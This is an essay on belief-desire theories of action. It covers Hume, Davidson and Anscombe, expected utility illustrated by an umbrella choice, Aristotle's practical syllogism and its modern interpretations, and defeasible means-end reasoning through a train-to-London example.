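# Belief-desire models of action and the limits of treating action as calculation

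## The belief-desire model of action

The belief-desire model holds that an agent acts because she desires some end and believes that the action will serve it. Someone reaches for a mug because she wants coffee and thinks there is coffee in the mug. If she didn't want coffee, or thought the mug held tea, that explanation would fail. The idea has a precursor in Aristotle's practical syllogism, a pattern of reasoning in which a premise about what is good and a premise about what is possible lead to an action. Its modern form comes mainly from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume and the twentieth-century American philosopher Donald Davidson.

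The model has spread well beyond philosophy. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, describes it as long dominant in psychology and still dominant in economics, and programmers have built software agents around it. It is also close to the way people ordinarily explain one another, which is why philosophers call such explanations "folk psychology". Petersson (2000), in *Belief & Desire*, reports that philosophers disagree about the model's standing. Some regard it as a trivial truth about concepts, some as a descriptive theory that could turn out false, and some as an academic prejudice. It matters how literally one takes the model, because if beliefs and desires together fix what an agent does, then one could in principle treat the agent as a machine that takes in goals and beliefs and produces an action.

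### The shopper and the detective

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might end up identical, but they differ in what counts as a mistake. If the shopper's list says "butter" and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be strange for him to correct it by changing the word on his list to "margarine". If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list, and changing the word corrects it. This contrast is now called "direction of fit", as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) notes.

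Philosophers have since applied the contrast between the two lists to states of mind. A belief, like the detective's record, represents how things are, and its holder should revise it when it fails to match the world. A desire, like the shopper's list, represents how things are to be, and it moves the person to change the world to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* traces this reading of Anscombe to John Searle's work in 1975 and points out that her passage does not mention beliefs or desires. On that account, she was separating two ways of knowing what happens, by having a true belief about it and by intentionally doing it.

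The "should" in the definition of belief matters. In 1994 the philosopher Michael Smith tried to do without it by describing only how beliefs and desires tend to behave. On his account, a belief tends to vanish when its owner has a perception with the opposite content, whereas a desire tends to persist and to push its owner towards bringing the desired thing about. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, collected cases that do not fit. An experienced driver on a hot, dry road sees what looks like a puddle ahead but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. A fair-weather football fan really wants her team to win, but loses that desire once the team starts losing. Defining belief by what a person *should* revise better accounts for stubborn believers, such as a man who admits that enormous black clouds are approaching and remains sure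 that it will not rain, because he still has the belief even though he ought to reconsider it. Sobel and Copp doubt that norms can explain the distinction either, because the idea that beliefs can be true while desires can only be fulfilled already presupposes it. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain belief and desire in more basic terms. In a particular case, though, asking what would count as the mistake is usually enough to tell the two states apart.

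A person can also have a desire without acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of desire gives the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango but has none in the house and does not feel like going to the shop. She still wants the mango, and would get one if it were less trouble. This example motivates a simple theory that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about, even if one never acts on that disposition.

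### What moves an agent

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume set out to prove that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will". By reason he meant the faculty that discovers truth, by proof or from experience. A merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to know what will pay off his debts. Similarly, learning that one thing causes another will not move someone to act if they care about neither. Hume later restated the thesis with reason defined as "the judgment of truth and falsehood", which brings it close to the modern slogan that belief alone does not move us.

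Beliefs still guide what a person wants and does. Hume gives the example of wanting a fruit because he believes it is delicious. If someone convinces him that it isn't, he stops wanting it. Similarly, a person who wills an action only as a means to something else becomes indifferent to it on discovering that it won't work. But Hume held that no discovery can show that a desire is mistaken if the desire doesn't rest on a false belief of this kind, because a passion is not a copy of anything and so cannot be an inaccurate copy. He concluded that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not going against reason. In the belief-desire model, reasoning therefore takes a person's basic desires as given.

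Holton describes how one thesis attributed to Hume, that beliefs are not sufficient to move an agent, grew into a stronger one, that desires are necessary. The stronger thesis rules out action that comes from some other state, such as an intention with its own motivating force. Immanuel Kant rejected even the older thesis, because he held that the judgement that an act is morally right could by itself move someone to do it. It is also not obvious how much of the modern theory was Hume's. *Hume and the Debate on ‘Motivating Reasons’* concludes that he cannot take part in either of two present-day debates about motivation in which writers invoke him.

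Davidson gave the pairing of belief and desire a name in his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". An agent's *primary reason* for an action consists of a pro-attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. "Pro-attitude" is a deliberately roomy term. It covers cravings, moral principles and passing whims, and it does not require approval: Davidson allowed that a man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, lays out the whole account as a set of conditions. If an agent does something for a reason, then there is some property F such that:

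- the agent has a pro-attitude towards actions that are F;
- the agent believes that this action is F;
- the pro-attitude and the belief cause the action.

Davidson illustrates the definition with a man who comes home and flips a switch, which turns on the light and also alerts a prowler. The man has performed one action, which fits several descriptions. He wanted to turn on the light and believed that flipping the switch would do it, so he had a primary reason for the action described as turning on the light. He did not want to alert a prowler or know that he was doing so, and the action was not intentional under that description.

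Philosophers have argued for decades over the causal condition. Davidson included it because a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. On his view, "he did it because he wanted light" means that the want caused the action as well as giving him a reason for it.

### From reasons to numbers

A primary reason explains an action after the fact, but it isn't enough to predict one, since people generally have reasons for several incompatible actions at once. A woman setting out on a long walk under a grey sky has a reason to take an umbrella, because she wants to stay dry, and a reason to leave it at home, because she wants her hands free. Davidson's definition can accommodate either choice. Picturing the agent as a machine requires the stronger assumption that there is a function, *the mapping*, that takes the agent's beliefs and desires and returns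 one action.

Expected utility theory gives it a quantitative form. Probabilities take the place of plain beliefs, and utilities, numbers that measure how strongly the agent prefers each outcome, take the place of desires. The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over every possible outcome o, of the probability of that outcome if the agent does A, multiplied by its utility:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

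The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella when there is a 60% chance of rain. Getting wet has a utility of 0, staying dry while carrying an umbrella has 5, and staying dry without one has 10.

| Act | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
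|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

So she takes the umbrella. A change in either her beliefs or her desires can reverse the choice. If she thinks the chance of rain is p, leaving the umbrella is worth 10 × (1 − p), which exceeds 5 when p is below one half, so with a better forecast she would leave it. Her choice can also change while the chance of rain stays at 60%. Suppose getting wet has a utility of 2, carrying the umbrella 4 and walking dry and free 8. She ranks the three outcomes in the same order as before, but taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she leaves it.

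The mapping therefore requires more than a ranking of desires. It requires a measure of how much worse a soaking is than an encumbered walk, compared with how much better a free walk is than an encumbered one. The absolute size of the numbers does not matter, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which act has the highest total. If two acts tie for the highest total, the formula permits either, so even this version of the mapping does not always return a single action.

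### Three claims behind the word "model"

Suppose the first table fits a real walker, who takes her umbrella whenever she thinks rain is more likely than not and otherwise leaves it behind. It is not so clear what we learn about her from this.

On the most cautious reading, the mapping summarises her behaviour. Economists who work with "revealed preference" use the theory this way. When they say that she prefers one option to another, they mean that she chooses it, or would if she had the choice. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) calls this view behaviourism and argues against it. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma, 2021) defends a behavioural reading, partly because it lets a researcher leave the psychology unspecified. The same formal apparatus can describe people who choose from habit, on impulse or after long thought,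 provided that their choices are consistent, and it has also proved useful for rats and pigeons.

People who offer the mapping as an explanation usually want it to show the sense in an action, or what the agent saw in it. Holton gives the example of a man who compulsively switches on every radio he comes across and gets no pleasure or satisfaction from it. "He prefers radios on" accurately summarises his behaviour but doesn't help us understand him. The woman with the mug is easier to understand, because she could consider her wish for coffee and her belief about the mug when deciding what to do, and an onlooker who learns of them can see the point of her reaching.

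The boldest claim is that the agent actually runs the calculation. On this view, the walker has internal states that represent the 60% and the utilities, and a process that combines them causes her to pick up the umbrella. This claim about her inner workings could be false even if the table fitted every choice she ever made and the wish to stay dry made sense of them all. It also goes further than the "mentalism" that Dietrich and List defend. They hold that beliefs and preferences are as real as electrons, but this does not imply that people multiply probabilities by utilities, and they refuse to reduce these states to processes in the brain. Okasha (2015) observes in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that philosophers typically side with the mentalists in regarding probabilities and utilities as psychologically real.

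Thoma's main argument is that even this requires too much. The preferences in decision theory have very detailed objects. For example, a person prefers drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when she is not running late, with enough left over for her flatmate. Someone who reaches for a mug without much reflection may well want coffee, and may be acting rationally, without having any attitude that detailed.

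People's choices depart from expected utility in many real situations, which counts against expected utility theory as a summary of behaviour. This does not settle whether people *should* choose by expected utility, which is the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on rational choice.

### Ways to depart from a stated goal

The walker might announce before she leaves that she means to stay dry, and then come home soaked. Staying dry is her *stated goal*, the goal that an agent declares or that someone else has given it. It may or may not be her *operative goal*, the one that guides her conduct. Her wet coat is compatible with at least five explanations.

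- She had a false belief. She thought the rain would hold off, or she took an umbrella without knowing that it leaked. Hume recognised both sorts of error, the mistaken supposition about how things stand and the choice of means that will not do the job. The mapping may have worked perfectly on bad information.
- A competing desire won. She did want to stay dry, but she wanted her hands free too, and her utilities were those of the second calculation. The winning desire need not be one she would defend, since Hume thought it common enough for people to act knowingly against their own interest.
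- Her stated goal was not the operative one. Perhaps she promised to stay dry only to reassure her family, and went out to feel the storm. She need not have been lying: she may have had the reason she gave and still have acted on another.
- She failed to carry out her choice. She settled on the umbrella, reached into the stand without looking and walked off with a stick. This is the shopper with his margarine, whose list was fine.
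- Something other than a goal controlled what she did. She leaves by the same door every morning, her hand has never gone to the umbrella stand, and on this morning neither the clouds nor her dislike of getting wet had any influence on it.

We can't tell which of these explanations is right from her getting wet once, but changing her circumstances might help. If she left the umbrella because she misjudged the weather, a reliable forecast should be enough to make her take it the next day, as Hume's account of the fruit suggests. If she leaves it again, offering her a light raincoat with a hood would test whether she minds having her hands full. If she leaves the raincoat too, what she said about staying dry begins to look doubtful, although someone walking out by routine would also pass both the umbrella and the raincoat. Petersson describes the same kind of check on a rumour that a man married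 his wife for her money. The rumour becomes much more believable if he divorces her when he finds out that she is broke.

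## The man who needs a coat: Aristotle's practical syllogism

The fullest account of the practical syllogism is in Chapter 7 of Aristotle's *De Motu Animalium* ("On the Motion of Animals"), a work of zoology about how the soul moves the body. Aristotle asks there why thinking sometimes leads to action and sometimes does not. He wanted a single explanation for every animal that can move itself. Klaus Corcilius notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s De Motu Animalium* (2025) that this range runs from people who act on reasons down to the humblest insects, and that Aristotle never used the expression "practical syllogism".

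An ordinary syllogism is an argument in which two premises yield a conclusion. Someone who puts together "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" sees at once that Socrates is mortal. Aristotle thought that something similar happens when people act, except that the two premises result in an action. For example, a man who thinks that every man ought to walk and that he is a man immediately walks. If he thinks instead that no man should walk now, he immediately stays where he is.

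### From a covering to a coat

The longest example starts from a need. Lightly reworded, its steps are:

1. I need something to cover me.
2. A coat would cover me.
3. So I need a coat.
4. I ought to make whatever I need.
5. So I ought to make a coat.

If there is to be a coat, Aristotle continues, there must first be something else, B, and before B there must be A, so the man begins by getting A. If B is cloth and A is wool, he goes out to shear a sheep. He reasons from the coat back to the sheep, then works in the opposite order. Vigo (2010), in *La concepción aristotélica del silogismo práctico*, describes how the desirability of the end passes down the chain. The man may dislike shearing, but if he wants the coat and can't have it without wool, shearing becomes something he wants to do.

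Two of the steps look weak. A blanket would cover him too, so needing a covering does not mean he needs a coat, which raises the separate question of whether wanting an end ever settles the means. The fourth step looks weak because people do not generally make whatever they need. Price (2016), in *Choice and Action in Aristotle*, calls this step either unreal or highly dependent on context, but also explains its purpose. Someone can need a coat without having any plans, and the fourth step turns the coat from something good to have into a goal that is up to the man to achieve.

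Aristotle sorts the premises of action into two kinds, "of the good and of the possible". The need for a covering belongs to the first kind, and the thought that a coat would do belongs to the second. "Good" here covers whatever the agent is after, including a drink. Vigo connects "possible" with Aristotle's narrower idea of what is in our power, which depends on the agent's abilities and situation. In a case that Price quotes from the *Nicomachean Ethics*, a spectator may wish for a particular athlete to win, but he cannot choose the victory, because nothing he does will bring it about.

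This division is close to the modern one between a desire for an end and a belief that some action serves it, and Vigo reads the practical syllogism as a version of "desire plus belief". He also insists that Aristotle's version differs sharply from Hume's, because for Aristotle some desires come from reason. A man can acquire a new desire by adopting a general rule about how to live. According to Vigo, the rule moves him only once it has become a desire.

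Aristotle adds that the man walks, or stays put, provided that nothing compels or prevents him. Casanova (2009), in *Una reconsideración del De Motu Animalium y el silogismo práctico*, suggests that things such as paralysis, a trap and the appearance of a rival might count as preventing an animal from moving. Price distinguishes between a hindrance that stops the man from ever starting the coat and one that interrupts him halfway, so that he was making a coat but never made one.

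How much the pattern predicts depends on what counts as a hindrance. If only obstacles unrelated to what the man wants count, such as paralysis and traps, the pattern is a definite claim that could turn out to be false. Vigo is also willing to count a person's knowledge that, for health reasons, he is one of those who should not eat the food in front of him. But any contrary wish could then count as a hindrance, and the claim would be only that people do what they want unless something stops them.

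### A drink and a puppet

Aristotle knew that people do not usually recite premises before they act. If a man thinks that walking is good for men, he doesn't dwell on the premise that he is a man. Debaters leave out obvious premises in the same way. Aristotle remarks that we act quickly when we act without reflection. Casanova gives the modern example of someone driving a familiar route who stops at the lights and gives way to pedestrians while thinking about something else.

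Price points out that the unspoken premise still matters, even though the man spends no time on it. In Vigo's example, a drinker accepts that alcoholics should avoid alcohol and sees that there is alcohol in his glass, but is unwilling to admit that he is an alcoholic. He can get this premise wrong, unlike the obvious "I am a man," and without it the rule gives him no reason to put the glass down.

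The simplest example involves hardly any thought. "I want to drink, says appetite; this is drink, says sense", and at once the creature drinks. (Imagination or intellect can also take the place of sense.) The example includes no general rule and no search for means, and Aristotle comments that the desire, once active, takes the place of inquiry. The quotation is from A. S. L. Farquharson's translation. Price translates the opening words as "I should drink", because the Greek verb form usually expresses necessity or obligation. Vigo argues that in this context it expresses the pull of the thirst, and Price likewise takes the phrase to express thirst, not a judgement. An animal can therefore satisfy the pattern without any idea of what it ought to do.

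*On the Motion of Animals* then compares animals with automatic puppets. A tiny movement releases the levers, which make the twisted strings strike against one another, and the puppet moves. The comparison illustrates how a small beginning can produce a large and orderly movement if the mechanism is right. Corcilius describes the mechanism Aristotle had in mind. Perceiving something pleasant heats the body, and perceiving something painful chills it. For Aristotle, desire is the perception together with these bodily changes. The heat or cold then expands or contracts the "connate pneuma", a gaseous substance near the heart, which converts the change of temperature into mechanical force that moves the tendons and joints. The whole process is almost instantaneous, and the animal is unaware of it.

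The physiology is long out of date, but it shows how small a role Aristotle gave thought in producing movement. Once the thirsty animal has recognised the water, it does not have to work out how to move its legs.

### Is the conclusion an action?

Aristotle states more than once that the conclusion of a practical syllogism is an action, and he says this is clear. His readers have found it unclear, partly because he also gives the conclusion as "I must make a coat", which sounds like a thought about what to do. Anscombe took the claim literally in *Intention*, as did the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum in her 1978 edition of the treatise. Vigo agrees with them, and Casanova argues against all three.

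Vigo's argument depends on separating two stages. The first, deliberation, is a search that takes time and may find nothing. If it succeeds, it ends in a belief about a particular means available now. In the second stage, the agent joins this belief to his desire for the end and acts immediately. Vigo calls only the second stage a "practical syllogism", and calls the earlier reasoning a "deliberative syllogism". Most of the coat example belongs to the first stage, because the man is still turning a general wish for a covering into a specific desire to make a coat. Vigo admits that "conclusion" cannot have its usual sense here, because the premises are states of mind and what follows from them is a movement, whereas in logic a conclusion is the same kind of thing as its premises.

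Casanova starts from cases in which the stages of a decision are visible from outside. In a lawsuit, the judge hears both parties, weighs their arguments and forms a judgement about who is in the right. If he is honest, he decides accordingly and gives orders that officials carry out. A dishonest judge may reach the correct judgement and then decide the other way. Casanova infers that deliberation always ends in a judgement, with choice and movement coming later. He adds that people can deliberate and then do nothing. A man who wants to kill a tyrant may find that he has no means to do it and give up, although he was reasoning about what to do. Casanova also cites akrasia, in which someone draws the right conclusion and acts against it.

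He explains the awkward sentences in *De Motu Animalium* as metaphor. The treatise covers all animals, and no lion holds the general premise that lions should eat deer. So "premise" and "conclusion" must have a looser meaning there than in an account of human reasoning.

Casanova suspects that he and Vigo may differ only in words, and he is largely right. Both think that deliberation ends in a state of mind, and that a thirsty animal drinks without drawing a conclusion in the logician's sense. *Is There Anything Logically Distinctive About Practical Syllogisms?* allows both descriptions, because it defines the conclusion as either an action or a proposition that one should do something, immediately followed by action.

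It is still an open question whether the coat-maker's premises lead to a judgement that then causes his action. Price thinks not. If the judgement "I should make a coat" caused the action, he argues, it would do so even if it had arisen without the premises, and the premises would become less important. But Aristotle repeatedly says that action follows the premises *immediately*, which seems to rule out an intervening cause as well as a delay.

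Price's own solution is that drawing the conclusion is already part of the action. He imagines calling on a friend who is at a desk, drawing and calculating. The friend asks him to come back later because he is making a cloak in a new style. This is a natural thing to say, even though he has not yet cut any cloth. In the same way, the man in Aristotle's example is already making his coat while he works out that he needs B and, before that, A. Price finds support in a corrected Greek text, in which "he makes a cloak" comes before the reasoning about what to do first.

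This works well for coats, because planning is a large part of making one. It is harder to accept when someone concludes that he should go for a walk but stays in his chair. Price has to say that the man is unable to get up or that something is hindering him, perhaps a contrary desire. Casanova can say that the man has judged one thing and done another, but he needs desire to explain why anyone does get up, since on his view, as on Aristotle's, a judgement alone does not move anybody.

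The choice between Casanova's and Price's accounts affects what the mapping from beliefs and desires should produce. If Casanova is right about deliberation, an agent who reasons from an end to the means reaches a verdict, and something else must turn that verdict into movement. On Price's account, an agent who has drawn the conclusion has already started to act.

### Is the syllogism a piece of reasoning?

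Corcilius reads the practical syllogism as Aristotle's analogy for how perceiving a desired object sets an animal in motion. He rejects the traditional reading, in which the syllogism illustrates human deliberation and its premises stand for the agent's thoughts as he works out what to do.

| | Theoretical syllogism | What it resembles in an animal |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | a thought | a desire, such as thirst |
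| Second premise | another thought | recognising something within reach that would satisfy the desire |
| Conclusion | a further thought | movement |

Someone who thinks the two premises of a proof together cannot help seeing what follows. Similarly, when a thirsty animal perceives water, the perception activates its desire, and the desire starts the chain of events in its body. Corcilius calls this a "law-like" account and holds that it gives the necessary and sufficient conditions for triggering movement. It is an account of what causes the animal to move, not of its reasons for moving. Morel (2008), in *Practical syllogism in context*, likewise places the argument in zoology rather than logic. He argues that the action follows necessarily, as an effect follows when one thing acts on another.

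The subject of the treatise supports this reading, as do the drinking example and the puppets. The human examples fit less obviously, because an insect cannot think that every man ought to walk. Corcilius replies that Aristotle habitually explains animals through human beings, the animals we know best, and that "every man ought to walk" merely stands for a desire. He accepts that the coat-maker deliberates, but thinks the same mechanism moves the coat-maker and the thirsty animal. In his view, the man just has to reason more before he recognises what he is looking for.

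Price accepts the analogy for animals that cannot reason but denies that it fully explains how people act. His best evidence is Aristotle's remark that the walker attends to one premise and passes over the other, leaving it unspoken. If the man were only doing something that resembled reasoning, there would be no difference between a premise he considers and one he skips. Corcilius had argued earlier that thinking interrupts or slows the normal course of events, which would explain why people act faster when they leave a premise out. Price finds it odd to describe thinking as an obstacle when the man would not know what to do without it.

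Price does not fully return to the traditional reading, though. Real deliberation involves dead ends and comparisons between easier and better options, and little of this appears in the syllogism. Someone who sees a person in need may consider several ways of helping before he decides to escort her home. His syllogism connects helping her with escorting her and omits the alternatives. Price calls the syllogism a "precipitate" of deliberation. We therefore can't tell from a syllogism how long the agent deliberated, or whether he deliberated at all, since Price allows that a syllogism can also set out the rationale of a spur-of-the-moment action.

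Corcilius has the better account of the thirsty animal, which has no reasoning to do. His reading of the coat example is possible, but it leaves the hardest part, working out what to do first, outside the mechanism that the syllogism is meant to illustrate. Neither reading implies that agents calculate every time they act, which counts against using Aristotle to support the strongest version of the belief-desire model, on which they always calculate.

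### The thing in front of the agent

Modern writers usually describe the second input to action as a means-end belief, a general belief about what leads to what. Anton Ford (2016), in *On What Is in Front of Your Nose*, finds this assumption among followers of Davidson and of Anscombe, and among those who invoke Aristotle as well as those who invoke Hume. He argues that Aristotle's view was very different, since the second premise concerns particular things and we know about those through perception.

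The difference is easy to miss because both kinds of belief usually come together. A thirsty man may know that water relieves thirst and that taps supply water, but to act on these beliefs he also has to recognise that *this* is a tap. Vigo discusses a similar example from the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A man knows that dry food is good for everyone, that he is a human being and that food of a certain kind is dry. He may still not eat the food in front of him, because he doesn't know that it is of that kind, or knows it and fails to use the knowledge.

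Ford concludes that the modern account cannot explain how anyone acts for a reason, because perceiving particular people and things plays no essential part in it. As a defender could point out, the belief-desire model has room for beliefs about particulars. The woman in the earlier example who reaches for her coffee believes that there is coffee in that very mug. But Ford's complaint is that the model does not require such a belief, and a theory meant to explain how her hand reaches the mug probably should.

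As a reading of Aristotle, Ford's claim is well supported by the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle says that the minor premise concerns the "last and variable fact" and that we must perceive such facts. It also fits "this is drink", but not every line of *De Motu Animalium*. "A coat is a covering" is about coats in general, and the man who thinks it may have no coat in sight. He reaches something particular only when his reasoning arrives at A, the thing he can start on now.

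### One premise and two walks

The practical syllogism describes well how action begins. It requires both a desire and a perception of how to satisfy it, since an animal drinks only when it is thirsty and finds water. When nothing goes wrong, it ends in movement and not just in an opinion about what would be good. It also covers creatures that never reflect, and people when they act without reflecting, as they often do.

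The practical syllogism does not explain which of an agent's desires becomes active. In Aristotle's two walking examples, one man thinks that every man ought to walk, and the other thinks that no man should walk now. Both assume that they are men, but the first sets off and the second stays at home. Vigo suggests that the first thought could be a doctor's standing advice and the second a warning about an approaching hurricane.

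Suppose one man has both thoughts. He wants to follow his doctor's advice, and he has heard about the storm. "I am a man" combines with either thought, so he can form one syllogism that ends in a walk and another that ends in staying at home. Corcilius adds that a desire produces movement only if it is strong enough, and Vigo says that the desire with more motivational force wins, but the premises include neither strength nor force. Expected utility theory fills this gap with utilities and probabilities.

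## The train to London: why wanting an end does not settle the means

A woman has to be in London by noon. The 9.40 train would get her there in time, so she decides to take it. The belief-desire model explains this easily, since she wants to be in London and believes that the train will take her there. But a coach or a friend with a car might also get her there by noon. She could have the same desire and the same belief about the train and still take the coach.

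### Affirming the consequent

Write L for "she is in London by noon" and T for "she takes the 9.40", with an arrow for "if ... then". Her reasoning is then:

1. L (what she wants)
2. T → L (what she believes)
3. So T (what she decides)

As an argument about facts, this would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If it is raining, the streets are wet, but wet streets don't prove it is raining, because a water main may have burst. Kaneko (2024), in *Practical Syllogisms*, finds the same form in the reasoning of a boy who wants to be an astronaut, thinks attending a certain school would make him one, and decides to attend it.

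The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright avoided the fallacy by changing the second premise to ¬T → ¬L, meaning that unless she takes the 9.40, she will not be in London by noon. T does follow from this premise and L. The train is now a *necessary means*, without which the end will not come about, rather than a *sufficient means*, which would bring about the end but might not be the only way to do so.

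Premises like von Wright's are seldom plausible. Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, gives the example of a doctor who decides to rub a patient to warm him. There must be other ways to warm a patient, and choosing between them is a typical part of reasoning about means. A necessary means can also be useless by itself. Small (2022), in *The Practicality of Practical Inference*, points out that you can't drive to work without starting the engine, but there is no point in starting it if the garage door won't open. The woman needs a way to get to London, and it hardly matters to her whether it is the only way.

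Kaneko thinks that even von Wright's version falls short, because it is valid only for *what* the woman wants and believes. Her wanting one thing and believing another does not logically imply that she will decide anything, and Kaneko gives up on the validity of such reasoning altogether. But the same is true of reasoning about facts, since, as Anscombe argued, logic cannot force anyone to believe the consequences of what they already believe.

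### Running the inference backwards

The British philosopher Anthony Kenny took a different approach in "Practical Inference" (1966). He accepted that people reason to sufficient means and looked for rules that would make this reasoning valid. Just as the rules of ordinary logic ensure that we never pass from a truth to a falsehood, Kenny wanted rules to ensure that we never pass from a plan that will satisfy our desires to one that will not. He called the property these rules preserve "satisfactoriness".

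In Small's presentation, L! means that L is to be the case. Kenny's rule reverses the direction of ordinary logic, so the woman may infer T! from L! and her beliefs whenever L follows, in ordinary logic, from T and those beliefs. L follows from T and T → L, so she may decide to take the train. The inference is good because carrying out the decision guarantees that she gets what she wants if her beliefs are true. The rule also permits her to decide to take the coach, for the same reason.

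Kenny's rule also permits some terrible plans. Let H stand for the woman burning down her house. L still follows from T, H and T → L, because adding a premise can't make a valid argument invalid. The woman may therefore infer (T and H)!, a plan to take the train and burn down her house. Anscombe thought it absurd that a logic of practical reasoning should allow any addition. She also noticed that the rule excludes sensible decisions. If the woman can't get to London without leaving home, she had better leave home. But L does not follow from her leaving home, so the rule does not let her infer that she should.

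Listing more ends can rule out the fire, but it can rule out the train too. If the woman also wants her house to survive, burning it down does not satisfy all her ends. But taking the train doesn't guarantee that the house will survive either, unless she believes it will be safe while she is away. Each end she adds makes it harder to find a plan that guarantees them all, and a plan may still defeat any end she forgets to list.

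Kenny later accepted that his logic needed to be supplemented with a logic for describing actions. Without one, he wrote, he had only "a wish-fulfilment logic ensnaring Midases and useful only to fairy godmothers" (quoted in Price, *On the so-called Logic of Practical Inference*, 2004).

Anscombe doubted that practical reasoning needed a special logic. Someone who sees the woman board the 9.40 can use T → L to predict that she will be in London by noon. The woman starts from wanting to be there and uses the same conditional to find a way of getting there. Small compares these two uses to travelling the road between Thebes and Athens, which is the same road in either direction. On this view she commits no fallacy, because she is not trying to prove that she will take the train.

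The philosopher Joseph Raz held that there is something wrong with accepting the premises of a valid argument, practical or not, and refusing its conclusion. But there is nothing wrong with the woman accepting every premise of the argument for the train and taking the coach, so by Raz's test the argument isn't valid. Anscombe answered that considerations can be grounds for an action if they show that it would achieve the end, even if they don't show that the end requires it. She seems to be right, because otherwise a hungry person would not be acting on good grounds in eating a sandwich when soup would have done just as well. If so, the grounds for an action often don't settle which action to take.

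### A strike, a sick child and a cheaper coach

Suppose that the woman has settled on the 9.40 and then gets three pieces of news.

- The drivers are on strike, and the 9.40 is not running.
- The drivers call off the strike, but her child wakes up with a fever and nobody else can look after him.
- A neighbour offers to sit with the child, but the woman discovers a coach that arrives at the same time as the train for a quarter of the fare.

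Each time, it would be sensible for her to drop the decision to take the train, even though she has only added a premise to her reasoning. She still wants to be in London, and she can still believe that if she takes the 9.40 she will be there by noon.

An inference that a further premise can undo in this way is *defeasible*. In *The Reasoning View and Defeasible Practical Reasoning*, Asarnow calls norms of reasoning defeasible if they endorse the step from some set of premises to a conclusion, but not the step from some larger set that includes those premises to the same conclusion. Generalising from experience is defeasible in this sense. Someone who has seen only white swans may reasonably conclude that all swans are white, and has to take it back on seeing a black one. Deduction is not defeasible, because whatever follows from a set of premises also follows when one adds more.

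One of Asarnow's examples is a person at a bar who wants to look sophisticated. She believes, correctly, that sipping the drink in front of her will make her look sophisticated for a moment, and it makes sense for her to intend to sip it. Once she learns that the glass contains gasoline, that intention no longer makes sense, even though her belief about how she would look is still true. New information can therefore undermine an intention without exposing a mistake in the belief behind it.

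Kenny's rule deals with the sick child, because the woman now has a second end, which taking the train does not guarantee. It fails for the strike because L follows from T and T → L no matter how many facts she adds. The rule therefore still permits her to decide to take a train that isn't running. When she hears about the coach, the rule permits both journeys and gives her no reason to switch.

Price mentions that an agent can protect such a conclusion by adding the premise that nothing excludes the action. That would help, but the woman could be sure of this premise only if she had already ruled out strikes, fevers and every other obstacle.

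### Logics that allow for a change of mind

Since about 1980, computer scientists have developed logics in which adding a premise can remove a conclusion. In default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced, a *default* is a rule that allows a conclusion as long as nothing contradicts it. An example is the rule that a train in the timetable normally runs. If the woman knows only the timetable, she may conclude that the 9.40 is running, but if she learns that it is not, the default no longer applies.

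Thomason (2010), in *Desires and Defaults*, uses defaults to represent desires as well as beliefs. Once the child falls ill, the woman has one default in favour of being in London and another in favour of being with her child. She knows that she can't do both, so applying either default blocks the other. This gives two "extensions", which are roughly sets of conclusions that apply as many defaults as possible without contradiction. In one she goes to London, and in the other she stays at home. Thomason's own example is a hiker who has forgotten her rain gear and can either go home for dry clothes, which means two more hours of walking, or stay wet. Thomason thinks the logic should only make such choices apparent, and that something like numerical utilities should be used to choose between the options.

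If desires had the same standing as beliefs in this system, the hiker could conclude from wanting to stay dry that she will. Thomason therefore gives belief defaults priority, but this still allows some wishful thinking. Someone who wants decaf coffee, and believes she can have it only if the café has some, could conclude that the café has some. To prevent this, Thomason adds a theory of planning, in which a plan is acceptable only if its outcome follows from the agent's beliefs and the plan's steps, without relying on the desire.

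Another approach treats practical reasoning as a kind of debate. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton held that the argument "I want this goal, and this action would achieve it, so I should do it" creates a presumption in favour of the action, which stands only if a set of critical questions can be answered satisfactorily. Walton proposed four questions, and Katie Atkinson extended the list to sixteen. Bench-Capon and Prakken list all sixteen in *Justifying Actions by Accruing Arguments*, and each piece of the woman's news raises one of them.

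| News | Critical question, reworded |
|---|---|
| The strike | Is the action possible? |
| The sick child | Would it rule out another action that serves a different value? |
| The cheaper coach | Is there another way to achieve the same goal? |

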